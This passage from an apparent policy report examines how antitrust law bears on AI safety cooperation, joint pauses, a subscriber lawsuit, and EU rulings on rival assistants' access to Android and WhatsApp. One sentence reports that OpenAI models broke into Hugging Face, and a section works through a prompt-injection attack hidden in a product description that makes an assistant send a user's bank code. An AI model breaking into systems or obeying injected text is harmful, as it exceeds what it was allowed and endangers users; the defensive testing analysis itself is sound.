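The 1993 law extended a 1984 law on joint research to cover joint production, and it suits joint testing well. Two developers could notify the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of signing a written agreement. If they then lost a lawsuit, they would owe only actual losses, instead of three times that amount. Just Security objects that safety researchers often need to talk before anyone has drafted a contract. This objection is fair for emergencies, but weaker for tests that companies plan months ahead.

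The history behind the 2015 law is much like that of AI safety. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC acknowledged that companies were reluctant to share information on cyber threats because their lawyers had warned them about antitrust law. The agencies said antitrust law should not prevent legitimate sharing. According to Just Security, enough uncertainty remained that Congress passed an exemption the following year.

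The 2015 law is poorly suited to distillation, because its definition of a cyber threat leaves out conduct that only breaks a consumer service's terms of use. Unlike the Schiff-Banks bill, it also excludes exchanges of customer lists and of information about future competitive plans. AI companies might need such information to identify suspicious customers or coordinate a release, but they could also use it to collude. Congress set the 2015 law to expire after ten years, whereas the Schiff-Banks bill has no expiry date.

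Business review letters need no new legislation. In 2014 the Justice Department used one to approve a platform on which companies could share information about cyberattacks. Just Security complains that these letters often take months, but in 2020 the Justice Department and the FTC promised to answer requests about pandemic projects within seven days of receiving the information they needed. A similar promise for AI safety would largely address the complaint about speed, though customers and state attorneys general could still sue the companies.

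Most of the antitrust experts questioned by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, rejected an exemption but thought letters or other official guidance would help. One preferred to let a standards organisation handle safety under existing law. Miller, a practising lawyer, likewise argues in the commentary *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing routes leave companies more room to cooperate than the debate suggests.

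### Does fear of the law deter cooperation?

Supporters' best evidence comes from Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. He told Congress that antitrust concerns had made members cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation, and that for the same reason they "have not had a conversation about how to counter it". Fear of the law is a plausible explanation for this caution, because the companies have a strong commercial reason to work on the problem.

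Other evidence is weaker. Just Security reports that employees of leading developers often blame their lawyers' antitrust advice for limiting cooperation, but the employees spoke off the record. The developers have also complained, but they would benefit from an exemption. Just Security's contributors had developed their own legislative proposal and advised the bill's sponsors. They also accept that cooperation is limited by commercial pressure and personal rivalries, which an exemption would not remove.

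In 2024 the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, predicted that without guidance or a safe harbour, cautious company lawyers were unlikely to allow significant cooperation between ordinary employees of rival developers. In summer 2025, OpenAI tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested several OpenAI models, including GPT-4o and o3. They looked for problems such as models helping with misuse or excessively flattering users. The companies relaxed some safeguards outside the models to make the tests possible, and published the results in August 2025.

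The exercise shows that antitrust law did not prevent all joint testing, even after the agencies had withdrawn their guidelines. But the models were already on sale, so neither company had to reveal an unreleased product or a launch date, and neither promised to delay anything. A lawyer who approved those tests could still reject tests of an unreleased model.

OpenAI's statements in September 2026 challenge the case for a shield more directly. According to Claims Journal, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, said the company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and saw no need for an antitrust waiver. He compared the talks to safety cooperation between airlines. This is strong evidence that fear of the law does not stop leading companies from talking. Lehane's statement also went against the industry's interest in getting an exemption, although OpenAI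 may have wanted to appear responsible and confident that it was obeying the law.

Lehane did not say that the three companies had agreed to slow down. Individual companies have paused without an exemption, but a company acting alone does not risk violating section 1. OpenAI, for example, paused some training after its models broke into Hugging Face. Nine days after Amodei's first essay, Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported that customers were suing over an alleged slowdown pact. Even if the lawsuit is weak, a company lawyer asked to approve a written agreement to pause would now have a concrete reason to hesitate.

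## The case for keeping competition law in full force

Supporters of keeping competition law in full force would give AI companies no exemption from antitrust law, either for sharing information or for coordinated delays. They think a company lawyer should hesitate before approving a joint pause. Rivals who agree to compete less should fear a lawsuit even if they mean well, they argue, because that fear prevents many agreements that would harm customers.

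Supporters of keeping competition law in full force have different reasons. US enforcers distrust companies that ask both for regulation and for permission to agree on limits among themselves. Antimonopoly writers, who see concentrated private power as both a political and an economic danger, want public authorities to decide how fast AI develops. Many antitrust lawyers think existing law already allows genuine safety work. The enforcers and the antimonopoly writers are awkward allies, since the Trump administration has resisted much of the regulation that antimonopoly writers want.

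### What US officials said

The Justice Department at first sounded fairly open to new ideas. In April 2026, an interviewer asked Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the Antitrust Division, about a recently reported partnership between OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to stop Chinese companies copying their models. He would say only that the division monitored such things, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026). But he was willing to consider "creative solutions" as long as the division could still crack down on unlawful collaboration.

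Assefi was talking about companies sharing information, which is much easier to defend than a slowdown. Amodei raised the harder question in his essay of 12 September. The Associated Press reported that he wanted the government to mediate safety talks between developers "or at least enable" them, and suggested that it could issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" without taking part itself.

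Ferguson, the FTC chair, gave the administration's first public reaction three days later, at Georgetown University. He said that "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies ask Washington to regulate them heavily and also to exempt them from antitrust law. Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, reports that Ferguson was giving a personal opinion, did not name Anthropic and noted that the president would set AI policy.

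Ferguson worried about combining regulation with an exemption from competition law. Regulation can make it expensive for new companies to enter a market, which protects the companies already there. An exemption would let those companies compete less with one another. With both, they would face little competition from newcomers or existing rivals.

President Trump was hostile too, but for nearly the opposite reason. Ferguson thought regulation would entrench the leading companies, whereas Trump asked on social media why industry leaders would want regulation that, if strongly implemented, would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". They may have had different rules in mind, because a licensing scheme with high fixed costs could entrench the leaders, while a strict limit on training could ruin them.

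Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, told a Senate hearing that there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption, because they could use it to collude and stifle competition. Republicans were divided, however, and the exemption bill then before the Senate had a Republican co-sponsor. By October the companies were requesting much more than a waiver for conversations, and that month the administration called their request "moat-digging", according to Law360.

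The officials have good reason to be suspicious, but a company can want protection from competitors and also be right that its next model is unsafe. Not every company backed the request, since OpenAI said it needed no waiver. The government could test the companies' sincerity by offering to protect only exchanges about security flaws. A company that mainly wanted to keep out competitors would gain little from such an offer.

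### Who should set the pace

Antimonopoly writers take the danger more seriously than Trump does, but they draw a different conclusion from it than Amodei does. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes serious harm from AI more likely, and calls the existing race for customers and investors "a recipe for the worst possible outcomes". But he points out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed limiting how fast all companies develop AI. Karpf doubts that the industry should police itself, even if Amodei's concern is genuine.

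The conflict of interest that worries Karpf arises because developers that all slow down together tend to keep their places, which benefits the leader. Even if the leader sincerely believes that a slowdown is necessary, this conflict makes it badly placed to decide when the slowdown should start, how long it should last and which companies it should cover.

Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission under President Obama, argues in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* that AI developers' decisions need to serve the public interest. Competition law cannot ensure this by itself, because it can stop two companies from agreeing to delay a model but cannot make either of them test the model properly.

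Many antimonopoly writers want new regulation alongside strong antitrust enforcement. The law review article *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* examines the companies and markets that supply AI, from chips to finished applications. It concludes that rules set in advance are likely to work better than antitrust cases brought after the harm. It also finds that important parts of the industry are stable enough to regulate even though the technology is still changing, and that regulation could encourage innovation among companies that build on other companies' models.

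One objection to this position is that if racing makes AI dangerous, more competitors could make it more dangerous, and breaking up the leading companies might speed up the race. Antimonopoly writers can answer that public rules change what companies compete on. Airlines compete hard on price and routes, but they cannot save money by skipping mandatory inspections. This answer works only where such rules exist and someone enforces them. In December 2026, no US federal law required developers to test frontier models before release.

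### The lawsuit over the September statements

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four customers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the company behind the Grok chatbot, in a federal court in northern California. The plaintiffs pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and want to represent paid subscribers across the country. They live in Florida and California, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*.

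The plaintiffs say the four companies illegally agreed to slow AI development, and that most of the coordination took place in public on a single day. Amodei published his essay on 12 September, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind responded favourably within hours. The plaintiffs argue that progress "slower than competition would otherwise produce" harms consumers, because subscribers would get less for their money.

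An antitrust case would be weakest on whether there was an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that a complaint must contain facts that suggest an actual agreement, and that similar behaviour by rivals is not enough. Three executives praised a proposal, but none of the public statements described in press reports committed a company to a date, a limit on training or a delayed model.

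The plaintiffs' best evidence may be Altman's reply. He welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements but wrote that "we do not believe we need to wait for an anti-trust exemption" before starting work. The plaintiffs could present this as acceptance of Amodei's offer. OpenAI could respond that Altman meant the work of giving the public confidence in its safety, which a company can do alone or through safety talks that antitrust law allows.

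A company can get into trouble for publicly inviting a rival to collude, even if the rival ignores the invitation. In 2006 the FTC accused Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupon inserts, of using a public call with financial analysts to invite its main rival to end a price war. Valassis settled. The FTC relied on the law against unfair methods of competition, which covers some invitations of this kind. Private plaintiffs cannot sue under that law, so the subscribers need to prove a completed agreement even if the FTC would not.

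Subscribers seeking damages would also have to prove a loss, and it would be difficult to show within a week of the essay that any model was worse or released later because of it. A court can block a threatened violation before a loss occurs, but the plaintiffs would still need to show that an agreement existed and was likely to hurt them.

The plaintiffs do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, or even for an antitrust exemption. This is partly because the Supreme Court, since *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), has generally protected competitors who jointly lobby the government, even for a law that would hurt their rivals. Anthropic can probably rely on this protection for the parts of the essay that asked for government action. The protection would be weaker for any part that asked competitors to act without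 the government.

Nick Rowley, the plaintiffs' lead lawyer, also made a safety argument, warning that AI could "kill us all" if powerful companies controlled safety through "private self-serving agreements". This is in tension with the claim that customers are losing out because AI will improve too slowly. The two arguments are consistent only if the public would accept slower progress when the government requires it but not when the companies choose it, which is roughly what antimonopoly writers believe.

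The case appeared to still be at an early stage in December 2026. The companies would normally first ask the judge to dismiss it, and that ruling would be the first real guide to how courts treat public calls for a slowdown. If the judge let the case continue, the plaintiffs could demand private messages between the companies, which might matter far more than the essay. A dismissal for lack of an agreement would leave open the harder question of whether a signed pause is legal.

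### Safety talks without an exemption

Some opponents of an exemption still support safety talks between developers. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request "a ruse", but they also propose a structure for safety talks to use "until real leadership arrives in Washington". They treat these talks as a stopgap. In their view, public officials should govern the pace of AI in the longer term, but those then in office were not doing so.

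American trade associations have long held meetings that could pose antitrust risks. They usually circulate an agenda in advance, have a lawyer in the room who can stop the discussion, and keep minutes. AI developers could do the same and send safety engineers instead of the staff who set prices or launch dates. The engineers could then discuss how an attacker got around a safeguard without mentioning when the repaired model would go on sale.

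Such precautions are weaker when only the companies apply them. Minutes that participants write themselves may leave out the most awkward exchanges, and the lawyer present works for the industry. A public official would be a more independent witness. CAISI could choose the topics and collect the technical results, while a Justice Department lawyer watched for discussion of prices, customers or release plans. The official's presence would make a secret agreement harder to reach and give a court a more reliable record, though it would not make an unlawful agreement lawful.

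CAISSI could also act as a trusted intermediary, passing on warnings about flaws without the commercial details, as the British government once suggested its own Institute might. It could do this without any new power to issue orders. But developers would have to trust it with their secrets, and its closeness to the White House could make some reluctant.

### Guidance without an exemption

Antitrust officials could explain how existing law applies to AI safety, which would be a middle course between a full exemption and no change. Supporters want the Justice Department and the FTC to publish guidance, answer questions about particular plans, or both. In a comment published by the Mercatus Center, a former FTC general counsel called the agencies' February inquiry into new guidelines "timely and welcome".

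The U.S. Chamber of Commerce found broad support for keeping competition law in full force when it questioned antitrust experts in November. It says most opposed a formal exemption but saw value in guidance. Readers cannot check this because the Chamber quotes the experts anonymously and publishes no tally. The Chamber also chose the experts itself, though it says they come from across the political spectrum. The responses are better evidence of which arguments antitrust specialists find persuasive than of how many hold each view.

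The Chamber asked about the hardest case, in which rivals agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. It offered two answers, that no exemption was needed or that "an exemption or guidance" was. The second answer combined two very different policies, and several experts distinguished between them. One preferred the second answer only if it meant guidance, arguing that agencies can amend or withdraw guidance more easily than Congress can fix an outdated statute.

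Experts who rejected an exemption gave different reasons. One thought courts could already handle legitimate cooperation, and wanted prompt answers from the agencies to reassure companies and set limits. The same expert warned that industries have often used safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards. Another argued that the leading developers had already shown they lacked the incentive to protect the public, and wanted regulation in advance. An AI company could take the first expert's view as encouragement to cooperate, but the second's would give it no reason to expect approval for a slowdown.

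At least one expert thought explicit coordination needed an exemption or guidance to avoid a "slippery slope", apparently meaning that informal cooperation could gradually weaken competition if nobody defined its limits. The concern is sensible because companies can still cooperate if the law is left unchanged, and they may decide privately how far to go.

Useful guidance would have to be specific. The Justice Department and the FTC once told hospitals and doctors that they could normally exchange price information through a survey if an outside party ran it, the data were more than three months old, at least five providers contributed to each statistic, and no provider supplied more than a quarter of the data behind it. AI guidance could set similar conditions for exchanging test results, but the numbers would need to change. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so it would be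 easy to guess whose model had produced a result, and a three-month-old security warning may be useless.

The agencies would need help to write such conditions. A competition lawyer knows why a launch date is sensitive, but may not know whether developers can describe a flaw without revealing a new capability. CAISI's engineers could advise on that, and the three bodies could publish the conditions together.

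The companies would also need to trust the agencies to keep their word, and there are reasons to doubt that they would. The agencies withdrew the guidance for healthcare providers in 2023, nearly 30 years after first issuing it. One of the Chamber's experts favoured business review letters but regretted not having more confidence in the current antitrust agencies. In September, Ferguson defended the FTC's separate role in antitrust enforcement after a Supreme Court decision weakened its independence. The decision left the FTC as beholden to the White House as the Justice Department is, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Defends Overlapping Antitrust Authorities*. The FTC's approval would therefore no longer give companies much protection if the White House changed its mind.

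### Could guidance protect a joint pause?

Guidance helps least with a coordinated pause, the form of cooperation that supporters of an exemption think matters most. According to an article in Lawfare, a pause may be the most valuable safety measure the industry could take, but it is also the kind of collaboration most likely to raise antitrust concerns. The Justice Department and the FTC could promise not to challenge a pause, but customers and state attorneys general could still sue. A judge might find the agencies' reasoning persuasive but would not have to follow it.

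The Justice Department settled its monopoly case against Live Nation, the concert company that owns Ticketmaster, in early 2026, but a group of states carried on. In April a federal jury found that Live Nation had broken the law. States could likewise sue AI companies that relied on a favorable letter from the department, and win. A court might also treat a joint pause as automatically illegal.

Those who want the law in full force see an advantage in letting people other than federal enforcers sue. Semafor reported that Assefi's predecessor, Gail Slater, lost the job after lobbyists bypassed the antitrust staff to press for an end to the Live Nation case. If companies can influence federal enforcers, the public is safer when others can also sue. An exemption would remove that protection for the agreements it covered.

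They also argue that private companies should not need legal protection for a joint pause. If a pause is necessary to protect the public, they say, the government should order it, which would remove the antitrust problem. Until then, each developer can stop work alone and all of them can lobby together for a law, both of which antitrust law already protects.

This reply is convincing if Congress acts in time, but a dangerous capability may appear first. Each company could then pause only on its own, at the risk of losing its lead. The strength of this objection depends on how soon such a capability is likely to appear and whether the leading developers would use an exemption honestly. Evidence about past cartels helps answer only the second question.

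The president may already have another option under the Defense Production Act of 1950. Section 708 lets the president approve voluntary agreements between companies that support national defence, which the Act defines broadly enough to include protecting critical infrastructure. Government officials chair the meetings at which companies draw up an agreement, and the attorney general, after consulting the FTC chair, must find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would work. Companies that follow the rules have a defence against antitrust lawsuits, including suits by customers and suits under state law. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this procedure in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic.

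Section 708 meets the antimonopoly writers' main condition, because public officials would decide whether companies may make an agreement and would supervise what they did under it. People who reject every exemption might still dislike it, since it is itself a limited antitrust defence. It is less certain that Section 708 could cover a pause in AI training. Past agreements have mostly organised supplies and transport, and a court might doubt that Congress meant the procedure for holding back a technology. Using it this way would also require a president who wants a pause, and in September 2026 Trump was describing efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy".

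## When a company refuses access to rivals on safety grounds

A company acting alone can limit competition in the name of safety. It can keep rivals' products off its phones or messaging service, or withhold its AI model from some customers, and say that access would be dangerous. Because the company may profit from the refusal, someone else needs to check the claim.

The main views differ on who should assess the company's safety claim. Supporters of voluntary cooperation would let the competition authority choose whether to consult safety experts, while those who prefer legal duties would require it to. A combined authority would use its own engineers. People who want competition law to apply in full would leave the decision to competition officials and courts, and require the company to prove its case. Legal protection for agreements between rivals would not affect a company that refuses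 access on its own.

### Who has to prove what

Article 6(7) of the DMA requires a gatekeeper to give other companies free and effective interoperability with the operating system features that its own services use. The gatekeeper may still protect the system's "integrity", but only with measures that are "strictly necessary and proportionate". These measures must also be "duly justified by the gatekeeper" (all quoted in Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate*, 2026), so a rival does not have to prove that access is safe.

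The scope of "integrity" is less clear. A malicious app that rewrites part of the operating system plainly damages its integrity. But it may not be damaged when someone tricks an assistant into emailing a user's bank details, because the operating system may still be working as designed.

The Commission took a narrow view in March 2025, when it told Apple how to open iPhone features to other companies' devices, such as headphones and watches. According to Wolters Kluwer, the Commission found that lawmakers had considered and rejected cybersecurity and data protection as separate justifications. It also said that a gatekeeper could not exclude other companies just because it did not trust them, since nobody else could verify that judgement.

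The general ban on abuse of market power applies to any dominant company, whether or not it is a gatekeeper. The authority first has to prove dominance and abuse. The company can then offer an "objective justification", such as safety, but must support it with evidence. To reject the justification, the authority must explain why the evidence falls short.

European courts have been wary of companies acting as safety regulators. In the 1980s the nail gun maker Hilti tried to stop customers from using other companies' nails, arguing that those nails were dangerous. The EU's lower court rejected this defence in 1991 because Britain had product safety laws and authorities to enforce them, and Hilti had never asked those authorities to rule on the nails. An AI company that cites a serious danger but has never reported it to a safety body could face the same criticism.

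The Court of Justice was more specific in a 2025 case about Android Auto, Google's system for using phone apps on a car's screen. Google had refused to make it work with an Italian app for finding electric car chargers. The Court held that such a refusal can be abusive even if the app could survive without access. Google could justify the refusal if access would compromise the platform's integrity or the security of its use. If the only obstacle was that the necessary software did not exist yet, Google had to build it within a reasonable time, but could charge an appropriate fee.

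British and American law divide the work of proof differently:

| Law | What the authority or claimant must show | What the company must show |
|---|---|---|
| DMA, Article 6(7) | A gatekeeper is withholding a feature that its own services use | The restriction is strictly necessary and proportionate to protect integrity |
| EU law on abuse of market power | The company is dominant and the refusal is abusive | An objective justification, supported by evidence |
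| UK Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 | A designated company has broken a conduct requirement | Benefits to users outweigh the harm to competition and depend on the conduct |
| US antitrust law on monopolies | The company has monopoly power and its conduct harms competition | A benefit to competition, which the claimant can then try to rebut |

The American approach is more favorable to companies that cite security. In *Epic Games v. Apple* (2023), a federal appeals court accepted that keeping other app stores off the iPhone made the phone more secure and private, and gave customers a real alternative to Android. Epic, a game developer, then had to show that Apple could achieve the same result with fewer restrictions, and failed. Under the DMA, Apple would have had to prove that the restrictions were necessary.

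### Rival assistants on Android

The European Commission opened proceedings in January 2026 to specify how Google must let other companies' AI assistants use Android, and adopted its decision on 16 July. According to the Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, about 60% of European mobile users have Android devices, and Google had reserved many of the most useful functions almost exclusively for its own assistant, Gemini. Users could install another assistant but could not, for instance, have it open a food delivery app in the background and order a meal.

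The decision covers 11 features. Some let the user activate an assistant, for example with a spoken "wake word". Others let the assistant gather information from apps, sensors and the screen, act in other apps, or use the phone's processing power and built-in AI models. Google must provide all of them free of charge, including on phones from other manufacturers. If Google adds a new function to one of these features for Gemini, it must give rivals that function at the same time.

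Google objected on security grounds, warning that giving outside apps such deep permissions would bypass hardware safeguards and risk a security catastrophe (Siddiqui, 2026, *Rival AI assistants could soon gain full access to Android features*). Apple (2026) supported the objection in a response to the draft measures, arguing that they would create "unjustifiable privacy and security risks", including accidental audio recording, access to personal data, and assistants taking actions in apps. Apple's support is more striking because it is Google's main competitor in phones, but Apple also has to obey Article 6(7) and would benefit from a weaker version of it.

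Another objection is that the measures conflict with the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU law that sets security standards for digital products. EPICENTER's *The DMA Compliance Trap* (2026), a think-tank briefing on the draft, argues that the Act requires companies to give software only the minimum access it needs. But some software needs access to other apps to work. An assistant that orders groceries has to operate the supermarket's app, and Google can allow that without also opening the user's banking app.

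EPICENTER's better argument is that the draft was designed for assistants that mainly converse, and had no procedure for revising access as they became agents able to act without constant supervision. A permission that is fairly safe for a chatbot may be much less safe for an agent that runs overnight unsupervised.

The final decision partly addresses this worry. Google may set eligibility conditions for five sensitive features:

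- controlling other apps through the screen
- asking other apps directly to carry out tasks
- changing system settings
- searching the data that apps store on the phone
- making suggestions based on what the user is doing

The conditions must be objective, apply equally to everyone and concern only privacy, security and integrity. Google must publish draft terms by 1 February 2027 and final terms by 1 May, when it must also start accepting applications. Google or an independent certifier then has four weeks to assess each application. Most of the new access must be available by 1 August 2027.

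Wolters Kluwer argues that these conditions give Google much of the control that the Commission had refused to leave with Apple. The five features are also the ones that matter most to a competing assistant. Google approves the independent certifiers, appoints the body that hears appeals and can revoke a certificate. It can also temporarily suspend an assistant if it has consistent evidence of practices that could cause users immediate harm, but the decision does not specify how strong that evidence must be. Some conditions are vague, such as the requirement that an assistant be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks".

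An assistant that can operate other apps can do far more damage than headphones if someone hijacks it, so the Commission had a good reason to treat the two differently. But this does not justify giving Google so much influence over which applicants pass the security test. A test needs closer outside supervision when the applicant's main competitor chooses it than when a neutral body does. The Commission will see the draft terms and receive regular progress reports from Google over two years, so it should be able to spot an obviously unfair rule. It will find it harder to detect whether Google is applying a fair rule more strictly to its strongest rivals.

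The Commission says it consulted Google, interested third parties and the public, and its technical experts met Google's engineers. It mentions no AI safety body in its published account. The AI Office's staff may have advised their DMA colleagues informally, but outsiders cannot tell what advice they gave or whether the Commission followed it.

The Commission was more open about expert advice in a second decision the same day, which requires Google to share anonymised search data with competing search engines and some AI chatbots. The European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) reports that internal and external privacy experts helped develop the anonymisation method. The method follows the draft joint guidelines on the DMA and data protection law. Google may assess whether sharing data with a particular company would create serious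 cybersecurity or data protection risks. The Commission could have asked AI security experts for similar help with the Android conditions.

Google appealed against both decisions in September. Its senior director for competition, Oliver Bethell, said the decisions would "weaken vital security protections on Android", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Google appeals against EU order to share data*. But Google asked for the immediate suspension of only one, the order on search data. A spokesperson quoted in The News International's *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (2026) said such requests were for cases that risked serious harm, and cited the privacy of European users.

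Google may still have believed its own warnings about Android. It had less need for an urgent ruling on Android because the search order takes effect in January 2027, while the Android changes are not due until the following summer. The appeals were still pending in early December, and no ruling on the suspension had been reported.

### Rival chatbots on WhatsApp

In October 2025 Meta announced new terms for WhatsApp Business, the service companies use to message their customers. The terms still let a shop use AI to answer questions about its orders, but barred companies whose main product was a general-purpose assistant from offering it through WhatsApp. OpenAI and Microsoft said they would withdraw their assistants before the ban took effect in January 2026, while Meta's own assistant remained available.

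Article 6(7) covers operating systems and virtual assistants, so it did not help the excluded companies. Hogan Lovells' *AI agents under antitrust and consumer protection* notes that the Commission presents the dispute as an example of using general competition law where the DMA does not apply.

Meta's main defence was that the chatbots generated more messages than its business systems were designed to handle. This technical claim raises the same question of proof as a claim about catastrophic risk or users' security would, because Meta had the best information about its systems and a competing product to protect.

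Italy's competition authority acted first, ordering Meta in December 2025 to suspend the terms while it investigated. The Commission opened its own investigation that month, at first leaving out Italy so that the two cases would not overlap. Meta then offered to let the chatbots back for a fee. Teresa Ribera, the competition commissioner, called the fee "not economically sustainable for competitors" (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*).

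On 9 June 2026 the Commission ordered Meta to restore free access within five working days. The Straits Times' *EU orders Meta to open WhatsApp to rival AI chatbots for free* (2026) reports that this was the Commission's first interim measure in a competition case since 2019. The order lasts until the investigation ends or June 2029, whichever comes first, and Meta risks a fine if it disobeys. Meta said it would appeal and complained that some of the world's largest companies would get free use of a service that many European businesses pay for.

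The Commission published the full decision in October. MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* reports that the Commission rejected Meta's arguments that technical pressures justified the exclusion, that rivals did not need WhatsApp, and that the fees restored meaningful access.

Meta's offer of paid access had already weakened the technical argument. If its systems could carry the chatbots' messages for a fee, the volume alone did not require a ban. If Meta needed the fee to pay for extra capacity, that would justify a charge based on cost or a limit on the number of messages, either of which would restrict rivals less than excluding them.

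To impose the order, the Commission needed only an apparent breach and an urgent risk of serious and irreparable damage to competition, not a final ruling that Meta had broken the law. Nothing in the public accounts suggests that the Commission or the Italian authority consulted an AI safety body, and there was little for one to assess. An engineer who understood messaging networks would have been more useful than an AI safety expert. A duty to consult the AI Office whenever a company mentioned a technical risk would have slowed this case without improving it.

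### Models released only to chosen customers

The safety reason is much stronger when a developer withholds a model that is unusually good at cyberattacks. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in widely used software. Anthropic decided against a general release. It gave the model to about a dozen partners, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the security company Palo Alto Networks, and to around 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. They could then repair flaws before attackers had a similar tool.

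In this case a safety body, the AI Security Institute, tested the model and reported that it was the first to complete a long simulated attack on a company's network. This result supports Anthropic's decision to restrict access, but it does not show that Anthropic gave access to the right customers.

A charge of favouritism is most plausible when a developer chooses which customers can use a restricted model. Suppose two companies sell software that searches their clients' code for security flaws, and only one gets the model. That company can offer a better product for months, and may win contracts that last for years. A developer might favour a company that buys its other products, invests in it or supplies its computing power, and call this a safety decision. The developer could also use the model in its own security software while refusing it to competitors.

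The excluded company would find it hard to bring a competition case. The DMA's access rules would not normally apply, because a powerful model does not make its developer a gatekeeper. Under general EU competition law, the company would have to show that the developer was dominant, which is hard when several developers have strong models and the leader changes every few months. The company would usually also have to show that it could not compete without the model. The Android Auto case made an exception to this requirement for platforms built for others to use, but a developer could argue that it never meant a restricted model for general use.

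A complaint about discrimination might be easier to win than a demand for access, because the developer has already chosen to supply some companies. EU law forbids a dominant company to treat similar customers differently if this puts some of them at a competitive disadvantage. US law is less helpful to the complainant. Since *United States v. Colgate* (1919), American courts have generally let a company choose its customers unless it is trying to create or maintain a monopoly.

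An investigator would need to assess the decision to limit access separately from the choice of customers. A model's danger may justify limiting it to 50 customers instead of 50,000, but it does not by itself explain why one qualified security company was accepted and its closest competitor was not. The developer could defend its choices more easily if it had published its criteria in advance, recorded why it rejected applicants, and let them reapply. It might reasonably prefer organisations whose software runs on billions of devices, even though many are large companies, because fixing that software protects the most people.

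The AI Security Institute could help assess how dangerous the model was and which safeguards a customer would need. It might also judge when other available models had caught up, which would weaken the case for keeping this one restricted. It could not determine whether a commercial relationship had influenced the list. A competition authority would have to investigate that by demanding the developer's emails and contracts. No competition authority in the UK, the EU or the US is known to have opened a case over a release of this kind by early December 2026.

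### A rival assistant asks to read the screen

The Android decision makes it possible to work through a request in detail. Suppose a start-up wants its assistant to read a shopping list in a notes app and order the items through a supermarket's app. The assistant needs to be able to read the screen and tap buttons for the user.

With the user's consent, the start-up can have live information from the screen on the same terms as Google, because the European Commission classes it as "ambient data", which is not among the five restricted features. Controlling another app is restricted, so the start-up must apply for certification to do that.

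Suppose Google refuses access, arguing that a prompt injection attack hidden in a product description could make the assistant open the user's messages and send a bank's security code to a stranger. The danger is real, because language models do not reliably separate the information they read from the instructions they should follow.

Google first has to show that the refusal is necessary. Gemini also reads screens and operates apps, so evidence that assistants in general can be fooled is not enough. If testers showed both assistants the same 1,000 malicious messages, and the start-up's assistant obeyed 60 while Gemini obeyed 50, excluding only the start-up would do little to protect users. If the figures were 300 and 5, Google would have a good reason to impose some restriction.

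Google then has to show that a milder restriction would not work. The phone could confine the assistant to the notes and supermarket apps, and require the user's approval before it pays or sends anything. Android already lets an app block others from capturing sensitive screens, such as those showing a bank balance. If the testers repeated the experiment with these protections and the start-up's figure fell from 300 to 8, the remaining gap with Gemini's 5 could be due to chance, and Google would struggle to defend an outright refusal.

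Google might still insist on the protections, but it could not use them to make the competing assistant tedious to use. The European Commission requires rivals' access to be as effective as Gemini's and to add no unnecessary steps for the user. If the start-up's assistant had to ask permission before every tap while Gemini asked only before a payment, Google would need evidence that the difference reduced a real risk.

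The quality of the evidence matters as much as the totals. Even if the start-up's assistant resisted all 1,000 attacks, its true failure rate could be as high as about 0.3%. (When a test finds no failures, dividing three by the number of attempts gives a rough upper limit on the failure rate, with 95% confidence.) If attackers reached a million users, 0.3% would be 3,000 people. The estimate also holds only if the test attacks resemble real ones, but real attackers study a product's defences and adapt. A certificate may also be out of date as soon as the start-up replaces the model behind its assistant.

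A safety body could settle much of this technical dispute by designing the attacks, testing both assistants under the same conditions and measuring how much each protection helped. Neither company should choose the attacks alone, because Google could pick ones that Gemini had already been trained to resist, and the start-up could pick ones that are easy to resist.

But the test could not show how many failures are acceptable. Eight successful attacks in 1,000 might be tolerable for an assistant that can only fill a shopping basket, but far too many for one that can transfer money. The decision also depends on how much users would gain from more choice, and on whether an approval step would drive them back to Gemini. The competition authority is better placed to answer these questions about markets and public policy.

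The testers also could not say whether stealing a security code from a working phone damages the system's "integrity". On the narrow reading in the Apple decision, Google might prove a serious danger and still have no legal ground to refuse access. The Commission seems to have accepted a broader reading, at least for assistants that can act, because it allowed privacy and security conditions for Android. The EU courts may have to decide which reading is right.

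The AI Office could contribute before any start-up applies. Google's draft terms are due by 1 February 2027, and the Commission will then have three months to comment before Google publishes the final version. Those three months would be a good time for the AI Office to propose a common set of attacks and a rule for retesting an assistant after its model changes. The certifiers will have only four weeks to assess each application, so they will need a test that is ready to use.

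## Which authority prevails when safety and competition conflict

A safety regulator may want companies to do what competition law forbids. In the US, the EU and the UK, the outcome depends mostly on whether the regulator orders the conduct or only approves it. Companies are usually safe from competition law when they obey a binding order, but usually not when they choose to act together, even if a regulator encouraged them.

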